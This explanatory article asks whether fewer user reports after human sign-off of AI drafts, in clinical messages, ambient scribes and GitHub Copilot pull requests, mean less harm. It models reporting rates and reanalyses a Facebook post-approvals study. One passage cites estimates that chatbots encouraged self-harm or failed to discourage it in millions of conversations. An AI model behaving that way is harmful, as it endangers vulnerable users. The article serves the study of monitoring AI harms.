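# Do Falling User Reports Show Fewer Harms When People Approve AI Outputs Before Release?

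## Approval before publication, user reports, and the question they raise

Under pre-publication approval, or pre-moderation, content reaches its audience only after a reviewer has accepted it. Moderators of mailing lists and web forums have worked this way for decades. More recently, hospitals and software teams have applied the same rule to text and code that AI systems write. The easiest way for an organisation to check whether the rule works is to count user reports. If reports fall, people may be seeing less harmful content, or they may be seeing about as much as before and reporting less of it.

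### Moderation before and after publication

Facebook Groups offer an everyday example. A group's administrators and moderators, called "leaders" in *Post Approvals in Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), can turn on the "post approvals" setting. Each member's post then waits until a leader accepts or rejects it, which can take hours or even days. Other members cannot see the post or comment on it until a leader accepts it, so they cannot report it either. With the setting off, posts appear immediately and leaders deal with any trouble afterwards. They may find it while browsing, or a member or Facebook may alert them.

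In post-publication moderation, content appears immediately and moderators review or remove it later, often because someone complained. HealthUnlocked, which hosts health forums, handles complaints this way. When a member reports a post, comment or profile, a moderator checks it for problems such as abuse, spam, personal information or unsafe content. If the moderator finds no breach of the guidelines, the content stays up, according to HealthUnlocked's *Why is the content I reported still visible?*. A report is therefore an accusation, and any count of reports will include some mistaken ones.

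The legal scholar James Grimmelmann calls moderation before publication *ex ante* and moderation after it *ex post*. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022), a study of Wikipedia, adopts his distinction and describes the drawbacks of each approach. When moderators act after publication, the damage is visible for at least a short time, and some of it may escape notice. Acting beforehand can keep harmful content away from readers, but it takes up reviewers' time and makes authors wait, which may discourage some of them from contributing. Software can do some or all of the checking.

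Most systems that check content before publication also moderate it afterwards, as Tran and colleagues point out. For example, members of a Facebook group can still report a post that a leader has approved. Reports therefore keep arriving after the rule changes, and it is natural to compare the number of reports before and after.

### Human sign-off of AI drafts

Human sign-off is a form of pre-publication approval in which a person must accept, edit or reject each AI draft before it is released. The power to edit matters because the reviewer can fix a draft and send the corrected version, whereas the leader of a Facebook group mostly chooses between approving and rejecting a post.

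Doctors' replies to patients are a common case. Clinicians at BJC HealthCare and the Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis receive more than five million messages a year from patients through online portals, according to WashU IT, the university's technology department. Software that drafts replies is meant to reduce this workload. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system at a large Dutch academic hospital in 2024. One language model sorted each incoming message into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork). A second model received the message and selected facts from the patient's chart, such as allergies, current medicines and future appointments, and wrote a draft. The clinician saw the message and the draft and could start from the draft or from a blank reply, but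 could not send the draft without reviewing it first. In September 2026, Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, described a similar tool for notes that explain test results to patients.

Clinicians' notes go through a similar step when they are produced by an "ambient scribe", software that listens to a consultation and writes a summary or a letter. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, guidance for the public health service in England, requires the clinician to check the scribe's notes every time and correct any inaccuracy before the text enters the patient's record. It also allows the organisation to delete the recording and the transcript once the clinician has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Deleting the recording makes sense for privacy, but it leaves anyone who later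 wants to know whether the clinician missed an error with little to compare the note with.

Programmers do something similar on GitHub, a website where they store and share code. GitHub's AI agent, Copilot, writes a change to a program and submits it as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the project's code. Copilot then asks a developer for a review, and the developer is supposed to check the change thoroughly before merging it or asking for revisions. Some projects require a set number of approvals before anyone can merge. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that developer's approval does not count toward the number, so a second reviewer must also approve the change.

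Approval of this kind no longer always comes from a person. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot give an approval that counts toward the required number. The option is off by default. A change that goes through on Copilot's approval alone was checked before publication, but no person signed off on it, so evidence about how well people review is of little use in judging that check.

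Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that this duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Readers of reviewed text may therefore not be told that an AI system wrote it.

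### User reports as a safety measure

A user report is a flag, complaint or incident entry from someone who received or saw an output. Its form depends on the setting. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted the posts that users reported in each Facebook group. GitHub puts a thumbs-down button on Copilot's pull requests and comments and lets users give a reason. In English healthcare, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists several channels for organisations that adopt scribes. Safety concerns go into local incident systems, which feed a national database, and concerns about a medical device also go to the medicines regulator through its Yellow Card scheme.

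Many errors are never reported. A clinician who corrects a wrong dose in a draft has prevented a harm, but no log will show it unless she also files a report. A patient who notices a mistake in a letter may not report it either.

Organisations still have good reasons to watch these counts. They are cheap because the people who meet the content do the checking, whereas a panel of doctors reading through old letters has to be paid. Reports also come in every week without anyone commissioning a study, so a manager can plot them and see at once when something changes. And they come from the people affected, who sometimes know things no reviewer could. A patient knows that she stopped taking her tablets in March, even if neither her letter nor her chart records it.

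A user report also identifies a particular output that someone can fix. Reports serve this purpose whether people report half of all harms or a twentieth, as long as the organisation acts on the ones it gets. But the proportion matters a great deal when the total is used to measure how much harm there is. NHS England tells organisations to audit clinical documentation rather than rely on reports alone. It also suggests comparing "reported and observed metrics", which is useful because the two may differ.

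### Less harm, or less reporting?

A hypothetical hospital lets an AI system answer patients' routine messages directly and receives forty justified complaints a month about the answers. It then requires a clinician to approve every reply before it is sent. The number of messages stays the same, and complaints drop to twenty a month. The director concludes that the rule has halved the harm.

She may be right, and the clinicians who read the drafts may be catching half of the harmful ones. But the hospital would also see twenty complaints if the clinicians caught nothing and patients, now seeing a doctor's name under the message, complained half as often. The number of complaints is roughly the number of harmful messages sent multiplied by the chance that each one leads to a complaint. Halving either figure would halve the complaints, and so could smaller falls in both. The complaints log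 can't show which of these happened, because it records only the harms that someone reported.

In Facebook Groups, members reported a smaller share of posts after leaders began to approve them, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took as a sign of better posts. Whether that reading is right, and whether it also applies to AI drafts, matters because a fall in harm and a fall in reporting alone call for nearly opposite responses. If approval has halved the harm, the hospital can keep it and perhaps let the system draft replies to harder questions. If it has only halved the reporting, patients are coming to as much harm as before, and the hospital is worse off than it was without the rule because it misses half of the warnings that would have led it to correct mistakes.

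### How AI drafts differ from users' posts

Studies of Facebook and Wikipedia are about people who write for other people. Some of what happens on those sites has no equivalent when a clinician checks an AI draft.

Tran and colleagues set out to test Grimmelmann's idea that people "think twice" before posting when they know that somebody will check. A member who expects a moderator to read his post may tone it down or not write it, so approval can reduce harm even if the moderator rejects nothing. The AI drafts in the Dutch hospital, unlike members' posts, could not improve in this way. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues report that the team fixed the models' instructions when it put the system into use, that every specialty had the same instructions, and that clinicians had no access to them. If review reduced harm there, it did so because clinicians caught errors in the drafts. A developer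 can use reviewers' corrections to improve a model, but somebody has to decide to do that.

The audience is different too. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied only groups with at least 128 members, so if one member scrolls past an abusive post, another may well report it. An AI-drafted reply to a patient usually has one reader, and the European Commission does not count private correspondence as published text. If that patient misses an error or lets it go, there will be no report. A note in a medical record may have no reader until another clinician relies on it months later. Code can have a huge audience, but most people who use a program never look at its code, and someone who reports a crash is unlikely to know which change caused it or who wrote that change.

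A person who signs off an AI draft often takes on something close to the role of its author, unlike the leader of a Facebook group who lets a post through. NHS England suggests that letters written with a scribe should end with a line saying that a health or care professional has reviewed the letter and "takes responsibility for the content". Patients of UC San Diego Health see a notice that a named physician "reviewed and edited" the message, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*. Lubell (2024), in *Never terse, always on*, reports a similar footer at Ochsner Health in New Orleans. The developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, go further. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI tool may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution. A human must review all of the AI-generated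 code, add the line and take full responsibility for the result. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans For AI Tool Usage* (2026) notes that this includes any legal trouble the code may cause.

Responsibility of this kind gives the signer a good reason to read carefully, which should reduce the number of harmful outputs. It may also change how recipients respond to those that remain. A patient who finds a mistake in a message her doctor signed could find it easier to complain because she knows whom to ask. She could also find it harder, because she would be complaining about a doctor she may have to see again rather than about an unsupervised chatbot.

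## How a harmful output becomes a report, and what a fall in reports can mean

A harmful AI draft appears in a complaints log only if a reviewer approves it and someone who receives it then notices the problem and makes the effort to report it.

### The expected number of reports

Suppose a service releases N outputs in a month and a share h of them is harmful. Each harmful output leads to at least one report with probability q, so the service can expect N·h·q reports of real harm. The remaining N·(1 − h) outputs are harmless, but people complain about some of those too. If f is the chance that a harmless output draws a report, the expected total is

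reports = N·h·q + N·(1 − h)·f

This counts each reported output once, however many people complain about it. A service that counts every complaint separately would have to replace q with the average number of complaints per harmful output, and f with the average number per harmless output.

Approval can change every term. The number of outputs, N, falls when reviewers reject or ignore drafts. Clinicians at the Dutch hospital could start from a blank reply if they didn't like the draft. The patient still gets an answer, but it is no longer an AI output, so any mistake in it doesn't count as an AI mistake. If clinicians threw away half of all drafts without regard to quality, complaints about AI replies would halve, but each remaining reply would be as risky as before.

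Review lowers the harm rate, h, according to the catch rate, s, which is the share of harmful drafts that the reviewer corrects or rejects. If she corrects every harmful draft she catches and adds no mistakes of her own, the service sends as many outputs as before and the harm rate drops from h to h·(1 − s). If she rejects them instead, slightly fewer outputs go out and the harm rate is h·(1 − s)/(1 − s·h). The number of harmful outputs is the same either way. Rejecting harmless drafts raises the harm rate without adding any harmful outputs. For example, if 200 of 10,000 drafts are harmful and the reviewer corrects 120 of them, 80 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful, or 0.8%. If she also rejects 1,000 harmless drafts, those 80 are among only 9,000 outputs, and the rate rises to about 0.9%.

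The reporting probability, q, may change because people feel differently about complaining once a person has approved the output, but it can also change because approval alters the mix of errors that reach recipients. Suppose that 100 of the 200 harmful drafts contain glaring errors, which recipients report 18% of the time, and 100 contain subtle errors, which they report 2% of the time. Without approval, the service can expect 20 reports. If a reviewer catches 90 of the glaring errors and 10 of the subtle ones, she halves the number of harmful outputs, but expected reports fall by 82%, to 10 × 0.18 + 90 × 0.02 = 3.6. The average reporting probability drops from 10% to 3.6% because most of the remaining errors are harder to spot.

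When mistaken reports are rare enough to ignore, the change in reports is a product of three ratios:

reports after ÷ reports before = (N after ÷ N before) × (h after ÷ h before) × (q after ÷ q before)

The product of the first two ratios is the change in the number of harmful outputs, and the third ratio is the change in reporting. A manager with a complaints log knows the left-hand side and usually knows N, but she cannot directly observe h or q.

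### One fall in reports, many explanations

For example, a hypothetical service's AI system drafts 10,000 replies a month, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. Without human approval, the service sends every reply, and recipients report 10% of the harmful ones, or 20 a month. After the service introduces approval, reports fall to about 3 a month, a drop of 84%.

Perhaps the reviewers catch 60% of the harmful drafts, so that 80 harmful replies go out, and recipients report 4% of them. Or perhaps the reviewers catch only 20%, so that 160 go out, and recipients report 2%. Both versions produce 3.2 reports a month, but harm has fallen by 60% in one and by 20% in the other. Other combinations fit just as well:

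| Catch rate | Harmful replies sent | Reporting probability | Expected reports | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 16 | 20% | 3.2 | −92% |
| 84% | 32 | 10% | 3.2 | −84% |
| 60% | 80 | 4% | 3.2 | −60% |
| 20% | 160 | 2% | 3.2 | −20% |
| 0% | 200 | 1.6% | 3.2 | none |

Harm could even have gone up. If the manager took the small number of reports as proof of safety and let the system answer harder questions, 4% of its drafts might be harmful. Reviewers who caught 20% of those would let 320 through, and if each had a 1% chance of being reported, the log would again contain 3.2 reports.

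With a catch rate of 20%, the service prevents 40 harmful replies a month and loses about 17 of its 20 monthly warnings. About 157 harmful replies still go out each month without anyone complaining, hardly fewer than the 180 before the service introduced approval.

The figure of 3.2 is also only an average. If reports arrive independently, about one month in 25 will bring none and about as many will bring seven or more, even if the service doesn't change.

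### Mistaken reports set a floor

Now suppose that users also mistakenly report one harmless reply in a thousand. Before approval, the service receives about 30 reports, of which 10 are mistaken and 20 justified. After approval, it receives about 10 mistaken and 3 justified reports, so the total falls by 56% instead of 84%. Even perfect reviewers could not reduce the total below about 10, because 10,000 harmless replies would still go out every month.

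This floor of mistaken complaints makes real changes in harm hard to see. Suppose reviewers who used to catch 60% of harmful drafts grow careless, and the number of harmful replies doubles from 80 to 160. If recipients still report 4% of them, justified reports also double, from 3.2 to 6.4. But the total rises only from about 13 to about 16, and chance alone moves a count of that size by three or four from month to month. The floor can also shift. If patients trust a signed message more and make half as many mistaken complaints, the total drops from 13 to 8 with no change in harm or in how often patients report it.

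Real services can have far more unsuccessful reports than this. According to Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026), Snapchat users made 22.1 million in-app reports in the second half of 2025, and the company took 6.9 million enforcement actions, fewer than one for every three reports. For false information, 795,267 reports led to 5,202 actions, or about one in 150. A report that leads to no action isn't always mistaken, since several people may report the same post and moderators also make errors. Still, a fall of 100,000 in reports of false information would be weak evidence that users were seeing less of it.

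All paid advertisements on Snapchat are subject to Snap's review and approval, yet the company removed 47,266 (58%) of the 81,976 ads that users reported after publication. So user reports about approved content can be fairly accurate, and many violations got through the approval process. Snap does not give the total number of ads alongside these figures, so they can't be used to calculate a harm rate.

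### Reports in total, per output, per view and per harmful output

Checking each report and counting only the justified ones removes the floor that unjustified reports put under the count. A manager still has to choose what to divide the count by, and that choice can reverse the conclusion.

A total count depends on how much people use a system as well as on how often it goes wrong. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people in the United States had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. It estimates that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by a factor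 of 1.7, while their share of all such conversations fell from 60% to a third. These are rough figures that apply OpenAI's data on ChatGPT to every chatbot, and the paper's uncertainty calculation gave a probability of only 59% that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

Dividing reports by the number of outputs corrects for this kind of growth. For self-driving cars, the equivalent is dividing by miles driven. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the number of incidents in a public database stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles drifted downwards, though the trend was too weak to rule out chance. For the invented service, reports per output are h·q + (1 − h)·f, so dividing removes N but does not separate the harm rate from the reporting probability.

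Outputs also differ in how many people see them. The same wrong dose may reach one patient in a message or 50,000 people on a public health page. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest accounts for this by measuring "prevalence", the share of all views that go to content that breaks a given policy. An item therefore counts once for every time someone sees it.

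A harmful post is also more likely to be reported if more people see it. If each reader has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a post with one reader has a 1% chance of drawing a report, and a post with 128 readers has a 72% chance. Comparing reports from before and after approval was introduced is therefore misleading if outputs now reach fewer people.

Even reports per view can be a poor guide to harm per view. On Snapchat, harassment and bullying made up 0.00097% of views and threats and violence made up 0.00233%, but users reported harassment 4.5 million times and threats 1.1 million times. Per view, harassment drew about ten times as many reports as threats. The comparison is rough, because users can report accounts as well as posts. At Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with *confirmed* user reports, so mistaken reports can't be the main reason for the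 mismatch. Dobi and colleagues point out that many harms go unreported, some users do not report content they went looking for, and rare kinds of violation produce too few reports to track.

What the manager of the invented service would most like to know is the number of reports per harmful output. With that number she could work backwards from the log to the harm. Rearranging the formula for expected reports gives

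h = (reports per output − f) ÷ (q − f)

The Pinterest work uses the same equation, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, to correct for the errors of a language model that labels posts. The share of violations that the model detects takes the place of q, and the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags takes the place of f. Pinterest can estimate both shares by comparing the model's labels with those of human experts, but a complaints log has no expert labels for comparison. With about 13 reports per 10,000 replies and f at 0.1%, the estimated harm rate is roughly 0.8% if q is 4% and roughly 1.6% if q is 2%.

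### Why a longer record does not help

A few years of monthly counts would not settle the question, and there is a proof of this. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2024) studied reports that New York residents make to the city about problems with street trees. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few damaged trees, or its residents may not report the damage.

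Their model has two parts. Incidents happen at random at an average rate Λ, say per month. Each incident then stays open for some length of time t, until the city deals with it or it goes away, and while it is open reports about it arrive at random at an average rate λ. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for random arrivals, the chance that nobody reports the incident in that time is e^(−λt), so the chance of at least one report is 1 − e^(−λt). Some incidents stay open longer than others. Averaging over F, the distribution of these durations, gives the chance p that the city ever hears about an incident:

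p = 1 − ∫ e^(−λt) dF(t)

This p corresponds to the reporting probability q. If the city has the same chance p of hearing about each incident, independently of the others, then the incidents it hears about also arrive at random, at the rate Λ·p. Over a long period, the average monthly count approaches Λ·p. More data makes the estimate of this product more precise, but it cannot separate Λ from p.

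In the invented service, 80 harmful replies with a 4% chance of being reported and 160 with a 2% chance each produce 3.2 reports on average. If harmful replies occur at random, as in the model, the monthly report counts also vary in the same way, so no statistical test on those counts could tell the two cases apart.

The proof applies when the city counts each incident once and ignores repeat reports. Liu and colleagues then use repeat reports to estimate λ, but an AI-drafted reply that only one patient reads will rarely produce more than one report.

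Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. In the United States, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but they don't have to. According to the FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*, these reports "cannot be used to estimate the incidence of these events". Whether someone reports a side effect can depend on publicity and on how long the drug has been on the market, and the agency thinks that increases in total reports are probably due to better reporting. By the same reasoning, a fall in reports about AI outputs may reflect less reporting rather than fewer harms.

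California's self-driving car records offer a rare check on voluntary reporting, because companies that test these cars on public roads must report every collision to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the monthly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on news coverage. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it only to 0.199. Journalists prefer dramatic crashes to minor ones, so a hospital's complaints log may well follow harm more closely than the database does. But nobody can know how closely without a second source like California's mandatory reports.

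### The report-to-incidence ratio

Reports can still support a conclusion about harm if there is some limit on how much reporting varies. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) worked out how to use reports to find out whether some group, such as young men after a Covid-19 vaccine or some groups of mortgage applicants, suffers more harm than average.

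They define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the probability that a person makes a report divided by the probability that a person suffers harm:

ρ = P(report) ÷ P(harm)

This ratio differs from the reporting probability because its numerator includes mistaken reports. In the notation for the invented service, where outputs replace people, ρ = q + f·(1 − h)/h. Each group G has its own ratio, ρ_G, the probability of a report within the group divided by the probability of harm within it.

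Under Proposition 3.2 of their paper, the group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate, is at least β/b if two conditions hold. The group's share of all reports must be at least β times its share of the population, for some β greater than 1, and its report-to-incidence ratio must be at most b times the whole population's (ρ_G ≤ b·ρ).

The proof is short. By the definition of the ratio, the probability of harm in the group is P(report | G)/ρ_G, and the probability of harm in the whole population is P(report)/ρ. Dividing one by the other gives

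relative risk = [P(report | G) ÷ P(report)] × (ρ ÷ ρ_G)

By Bayes' rule, the part in square brackets equals the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population, which is at least β. The second part is at least 1/b, because ρ_G is at most b·ρ. Their product is therefore at least β/b.

Dai and colleagues illustrate this with b = 1.25 and β = 1.75. For example, a group might make up 10% of the population and 17.5% of the reports. If no group's report-to-incidence ratio exceeds the average by more than 25%, the group's rate of harm is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. Calculating this minimum doesn't require knowing what share of harms people report, as long as that share and the number of mistaken reports don't vary too much between groups.

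### From groups to periods

The same reasoning can be applied to the periods before and after approval. This step is this reference's own; Dai and colleagues compare groups and do not take it. Write R₀ and R₁ for the number of reports before and after, H₀ and H₁ for the number of harmful outputs, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ for the two report-to-incidence ratios. Since H = R/ρ in each period,

H₁ ÷ H₀ = (R₁ ÷ R₀) × (ρ₀ ÷ ρ₁)

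If the report-to-incidence ratio fell by at most a factor b, then ρ₀/ρ₁ is at most b, and

H₁ ÷ H₀ ≤ b × (R₁ ÷ R₀)

Harm after approval, as a fraction of harm before, is at most b times the report ratio. This is an upper limit because the danger here is that people report too little. The proposition about groups covers the case where a group may report too much, so it gives a lower limit on harm.

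In the invented service without mistaken reports, R₁/R₀ is 0.16. If reporting did not change, b is 1 and harm has fallen to 16% of its earlier level. If the reporting probability fell from 10% to 4%, b is 2.5 and the limit is 40%, as in the version where reviewers catch 60% of harmful drafts. If it fell from 10% to 2%, b is 5 and the limit is 80%. Once b reaches 6.25, the limit is 100% and the fall in reports no longer shows that harm fell. This break-even value is the number of reports before divided by the number after.

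The value of b has to match the kind of reports used in the calculation. With ten mistaken reports a month in both periods, the version with a catch rate of 20% goes from 29.8 reports for 200 harmful replies to 13 for 160. Its report-to-incidence ratio drops by a factor of 1.8, while its reporting probability drops by a factor of 5. Using the factor of 1.8 with all reports gives a limit of 80%, as does using the factor of 5 with justified reports only. Combining the factor of 1.8 with the 84% fall in justified reports would give 29%, which is far too low.

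Small counts are another source of error. With 20 reports in the month before approval and 3 in the month after, the usual 95% confidence interval for the report ratio extends up to about 0.5. With 240 reports in the year before and 38 in the year after, the upper end is only about 0.22. A careful manager would multiply b by the upper end of the interval.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that biases in AI incident data cancel out in a comparison of two periods, provided the biases are stable and the method of measurement stays the same. That amounts to setting b at 1. This is a reasonable starting point for two ordinary years, but approval puts a person between the system and the recipient, which may change both the errors that remain and how the people who see them behave.

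Their own chatbot figures suggest how far the ratio can move. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while estimated harm rose by a factor of 1.7, so entries per harmful conversation rose by a factor of about 3.6. This figure is very rough because it starts from only two entries, and it reflects a rise in news coverage, not a fall in user reports. In New York, Liu and colleagues found that reports about comparable tree problems came in three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. The chance that a problem is ever reported differs by at most a factor of three, and by less where most problems are eventually reported. Dai and colleagues simulated three patterns of complaint among rejected mortgage applicants. The highest report-to-incidence ratio of any group was 1.4, 2.3 or 2.7 times the average, depending on the pattern.

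None of these figures comes from an approval step, but together they make a factor of 2 or 3 look quite possible. If b were 3, then leaving chance aside, harm in the invented service would be at most 48% of its earlier level, and the manager could reasonably conclude that approval had at least halved it. For the hospital director whose complaints fell from forty to twenty, the limit would be 150%, so harm to her patients could have risen by half.

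## Facebook Groups: what happened to reports when posts needed approval

Few researchers have counted user reports before and after an approval rule began. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did so for thousands of Facebook groups. Members reported about one post in 130 before group leaders had to approve posts, and about one in 1,000 afterward.

### How the study compared groups

The data cover March to July 2021, when the leaders of 8,767 groups turned on post approvals. The researchers compared these groups with 224,635 that left the setting off, a random half of those large and active enough to qualify.

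A direct comparison would have been misleading because leaders turn approval on in response to what is happening in their groups. Groups that adopted it had become busier over the preceding weeks, and moderation often surged on the day of the switch. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that leaders may have been reacting to "a significant negative event".

To see how suddenly groups changed before turning on post approval, the researchers trained classifiers, programs that predict from a group's recent record whether its leaders are about to turn it on. A classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random adopting group above a random non-adopting one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among groups that had looked alike four weeks before the switch, data from that earlier week gave a score of 0.53. Moderation data right up to the switch raised the score to 0.77, while data on ordinary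 activity, such as posts and comments, raised it only to 0.65. The adopting groups therefore differed from the others mostly in moderation, and mostly just before the switch.

The study therefore used propensity score matching. A model estimated from each group's record how likely its leaders were to turn approval on, and the researchers paired each group that did so with one that had almost the same estimated chance but did not. The record included posts, comments, reactions, deletions, reports and removals of members. It covered five days spread over the four weeks before the switch, plus the day of the switch up to the hour it happened. Of the adopting groups, 1,426 (16%) had no close enough match, which left 7,341 pairs. The study followed both groups in each pair for 28 days.

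### What changed once approval was on

The adopting groups published about 80 posts a day on average before they required post approval and about 30 after, while the matched groups showed no such drop. Members also submitted fewer posts, falling from 76 a day on day 1 to 58 on day 28. Leaders approved about 63% of submissions throughout.

Members of groups that adopted post approval reported about 0.75% of posts before the change and about 0.10% after it. In the matched groups, the share fell from 0.78% to 0.60%.

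The posts that appeared got more attention. Comments per post rose from about 7.6 on the day before the switch to 13.4 on day 28, and reactions and time spent per post also rose. Total comments fell from about 402 a day to 233, but the number of posts fell by a larger proportion.

Dividing the average of 402 comments by the average of 80 posts gives about 5 comments per post, not 7.6, because the researchers calculated the ratio for each group and then averaged over groups. A group with three posts a day therefore counts as much as one with three hundred. The share of posts reported is also an average over groups, so it describes a typical group better than Facebook as a whole. Any calculation that combines it with other averages, including those below, is approximate.

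Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked the results with a regression that compared the two sets of groups in the fourth week after the switch, adjusting for each group's figures in the fourth week before it. They measured effects in standard deviations, which show how widely groups differ from one another. Posts fell by 0.35 standard deviations, posts reported (per post) by 0.15, posts deleted (per post) by 0.55 and removals of members by 0.07. Comments per post rose by 0.14.

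An effect of 0.15 standard deviations is compatible with a fall from 0.75% to 0.10% if groups differ greatly in how often their members report posts. The adopting groups ended up about half a percentage point below the matched ones. If that half point is 0.15 standard deviations, one standard deviation is more than three points, several times the average. Many groups must therefore have very low reporting rates, and a few must have very high ones.

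### Could members simply have reported less?

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues interpret the fall in reports as a sign of better posts. The rival explanation, that members became less likely to report bad posts, would require a very large change in their behaviour.

The share of posts reported fell to 13% of its earlier level in the groups that adopted approval (0.10 ÷ 0.75) and to 77% in the matched groups (0.60 ÷ 0.78). The first figure is 17% of the second, so members of the adopting groups reported about one-sixth as many of the posts they saw as they probably would have without approval.

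The reporting probability would have to fall by a factor of 5.8 to explain the whole drop in reports, well beyond the factors of 2 or 3 that seemed plausible from other reporting data. If it did fall by a factor of 3, then by the bound from the previous section, harm per post would still be at most about 52% of what it would have been without post approval.

Lower exposure doesn't support the rival explanation either. Approved posts drew 1.8 times as many comments as posts did before approval was required. If readers per post rose in proportion, each reader's chance of reporting a harmful post would have to fall about tenfold to produce the same drop in reports. Comments are only a rough guide to readership, since more interesting posts may draw more comments from the same number of readers, but posts that reached far fewer people would be unlikely to get nearly twice as many comments.

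Members have a reason to report less when posts need approval. A reported post appears on the group leaders' dashboard under "Reported by Members", according to *Moderation tools & systems for Meta Groups*, a guide from Netsafe, New Zealand's online safety organisation. The complaint goes to the people who let the post through, so a member may well see no point in sending it. Nobody knows how strong this effect was, because the researchers counted activity and did not have anyone read and judge a sample of posts. They therefore could not measure the reporting probability before or after the switch.

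### What the leaders' rejections could explain

Leaders rejected 37% of submissions, whereas members had reported less than 1% of posts before approval was required. Leaders were rejecting about 49 posts for every one that members used to report, enough that they could have removed nearly all of the posts that used to cause trouble.

The effect of filtering on reports depends on which posts leaders rejected. If submissions were of the same quality as before, members would have reported about 5.8 of every 1,000 without approval, based on the earlier rate and the drop in the matched groups. With approval, leaders publish 630 of every 1,000, and members report 0.10% of those, or about 0.6. If filtering explains the whole difference, leaders kept out 5.2 of the 5.8, a catch rate of 89%. Rejecting posts at random would have kept out only 37% and left the share of published posts reported unchanged.

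A catch rate of 89% is high but plausible. Leaders wrote the group's rules and know its members, and much of what people report, such as spam and insults, takes seconds to recognise. Leaders also seem to have put more effort into moderation. The share of their time in the group that they spent on moderation tools rose from about 25% to about 45%. The average wait for a decision was under 2.7 hours in half of the groups.

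The catch rate could also have been much lower if members were submitting better posts, reporting less, or both. The table shows some combinations that would produce the observed fall in reports. "Reportable" posts are those members would have reported under the old rule. The last column compares the published posts with what would have appeared without approval.

| Reportable posts among submissions | Members' reporting | Catch rate needed | Reportable share of published posts |
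|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | 89% | −83% |
| halved | unchanged | 78% | −83% |
| unchanged | halved | 78% | −65% |
| halved | halved | 56% | −65% |
| unchanged | down to about a sixth | 37% (random rejection) | none |

Even the rows with better results may make the approval rule look more effective than it is if leaders mostly stop the posts that members report most readily, as in the earlier example of glaring and subtle errors.

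If filtering were the main cause, we might expect reports to fall most where leaders were strictest. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues divided the groups into quarters by the share of posts that leaders approved. In the most lenient quarter, where leaders approved at least 84% of posts, the effect on reports was 0.15 standard deviations, the same as in the whole sample. They take this as a sign that the decrease in problematic content is robust. It could just as well mean that members reported fewer of the problems they saw, because members who see no point in reporting to the approver would report less however many posts the approver rejected.

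Neither interpretation is safe, because even lenient leaders reject far more posts than members used to report. A leader who approves 95% of submissions rejects nearly seven posts for every one that members used to report. That is enough to explain the fall in reports if she rejects the posts members would have reported. Ruling out filtering would require groups where leaders approved almost everything, say 99.9%, and reports still fell.

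The paper also describes these quarters inconsistently. Its chart labels and the passage about reports treat the top quarter as the groups with the highest approval rates. The passage about leaders' time describes the same quarter as groups with lower approval rates, where leaders spent more time in their groups after the switch. It would make sense for strict leaders to be busier, but the finding as printed could apply to the groups that approved most or those that approved least. This matters less for the result on reports, which fell significantly in all four quarters.

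Deletions fell much more than reports did, but this is not independent confirmation that there were fewer harms, because the people who delete posts are also the people who approve them. Before the switch, leaders who disliked a post had to delete it. Afterwards, they could reject it before it appeared, and they would rarely delete a post they had just approved. Deletions would therefore drop whether leaders screened posts well or accepted them without much thought and never went back to them. Removals of members have the same weakness as evidence.

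Comments, reactions and time spent at least come from the members, but they measure interest, and an inflammatory post can get plenty of comments. Members also had fewer than half as many posts to look at, so some rise per post was to be expected anyway.

### Regression to the mean

If a leader turns on approval during a crisis, reports would probably fall anyway, because most crises pass. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people select a case because its latest figure was extreme, that figure was usually due partly to luck or a passing event, so the next one is likely to be closer to normal. The effect can be very large. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, followed chronically ill members of a health plan for two years with no special programme. The most expensive fifth cost an average of between $20,000 and $27,000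 each in the first year, depending on the illness, and between $7,000 and $10,000 in the second.

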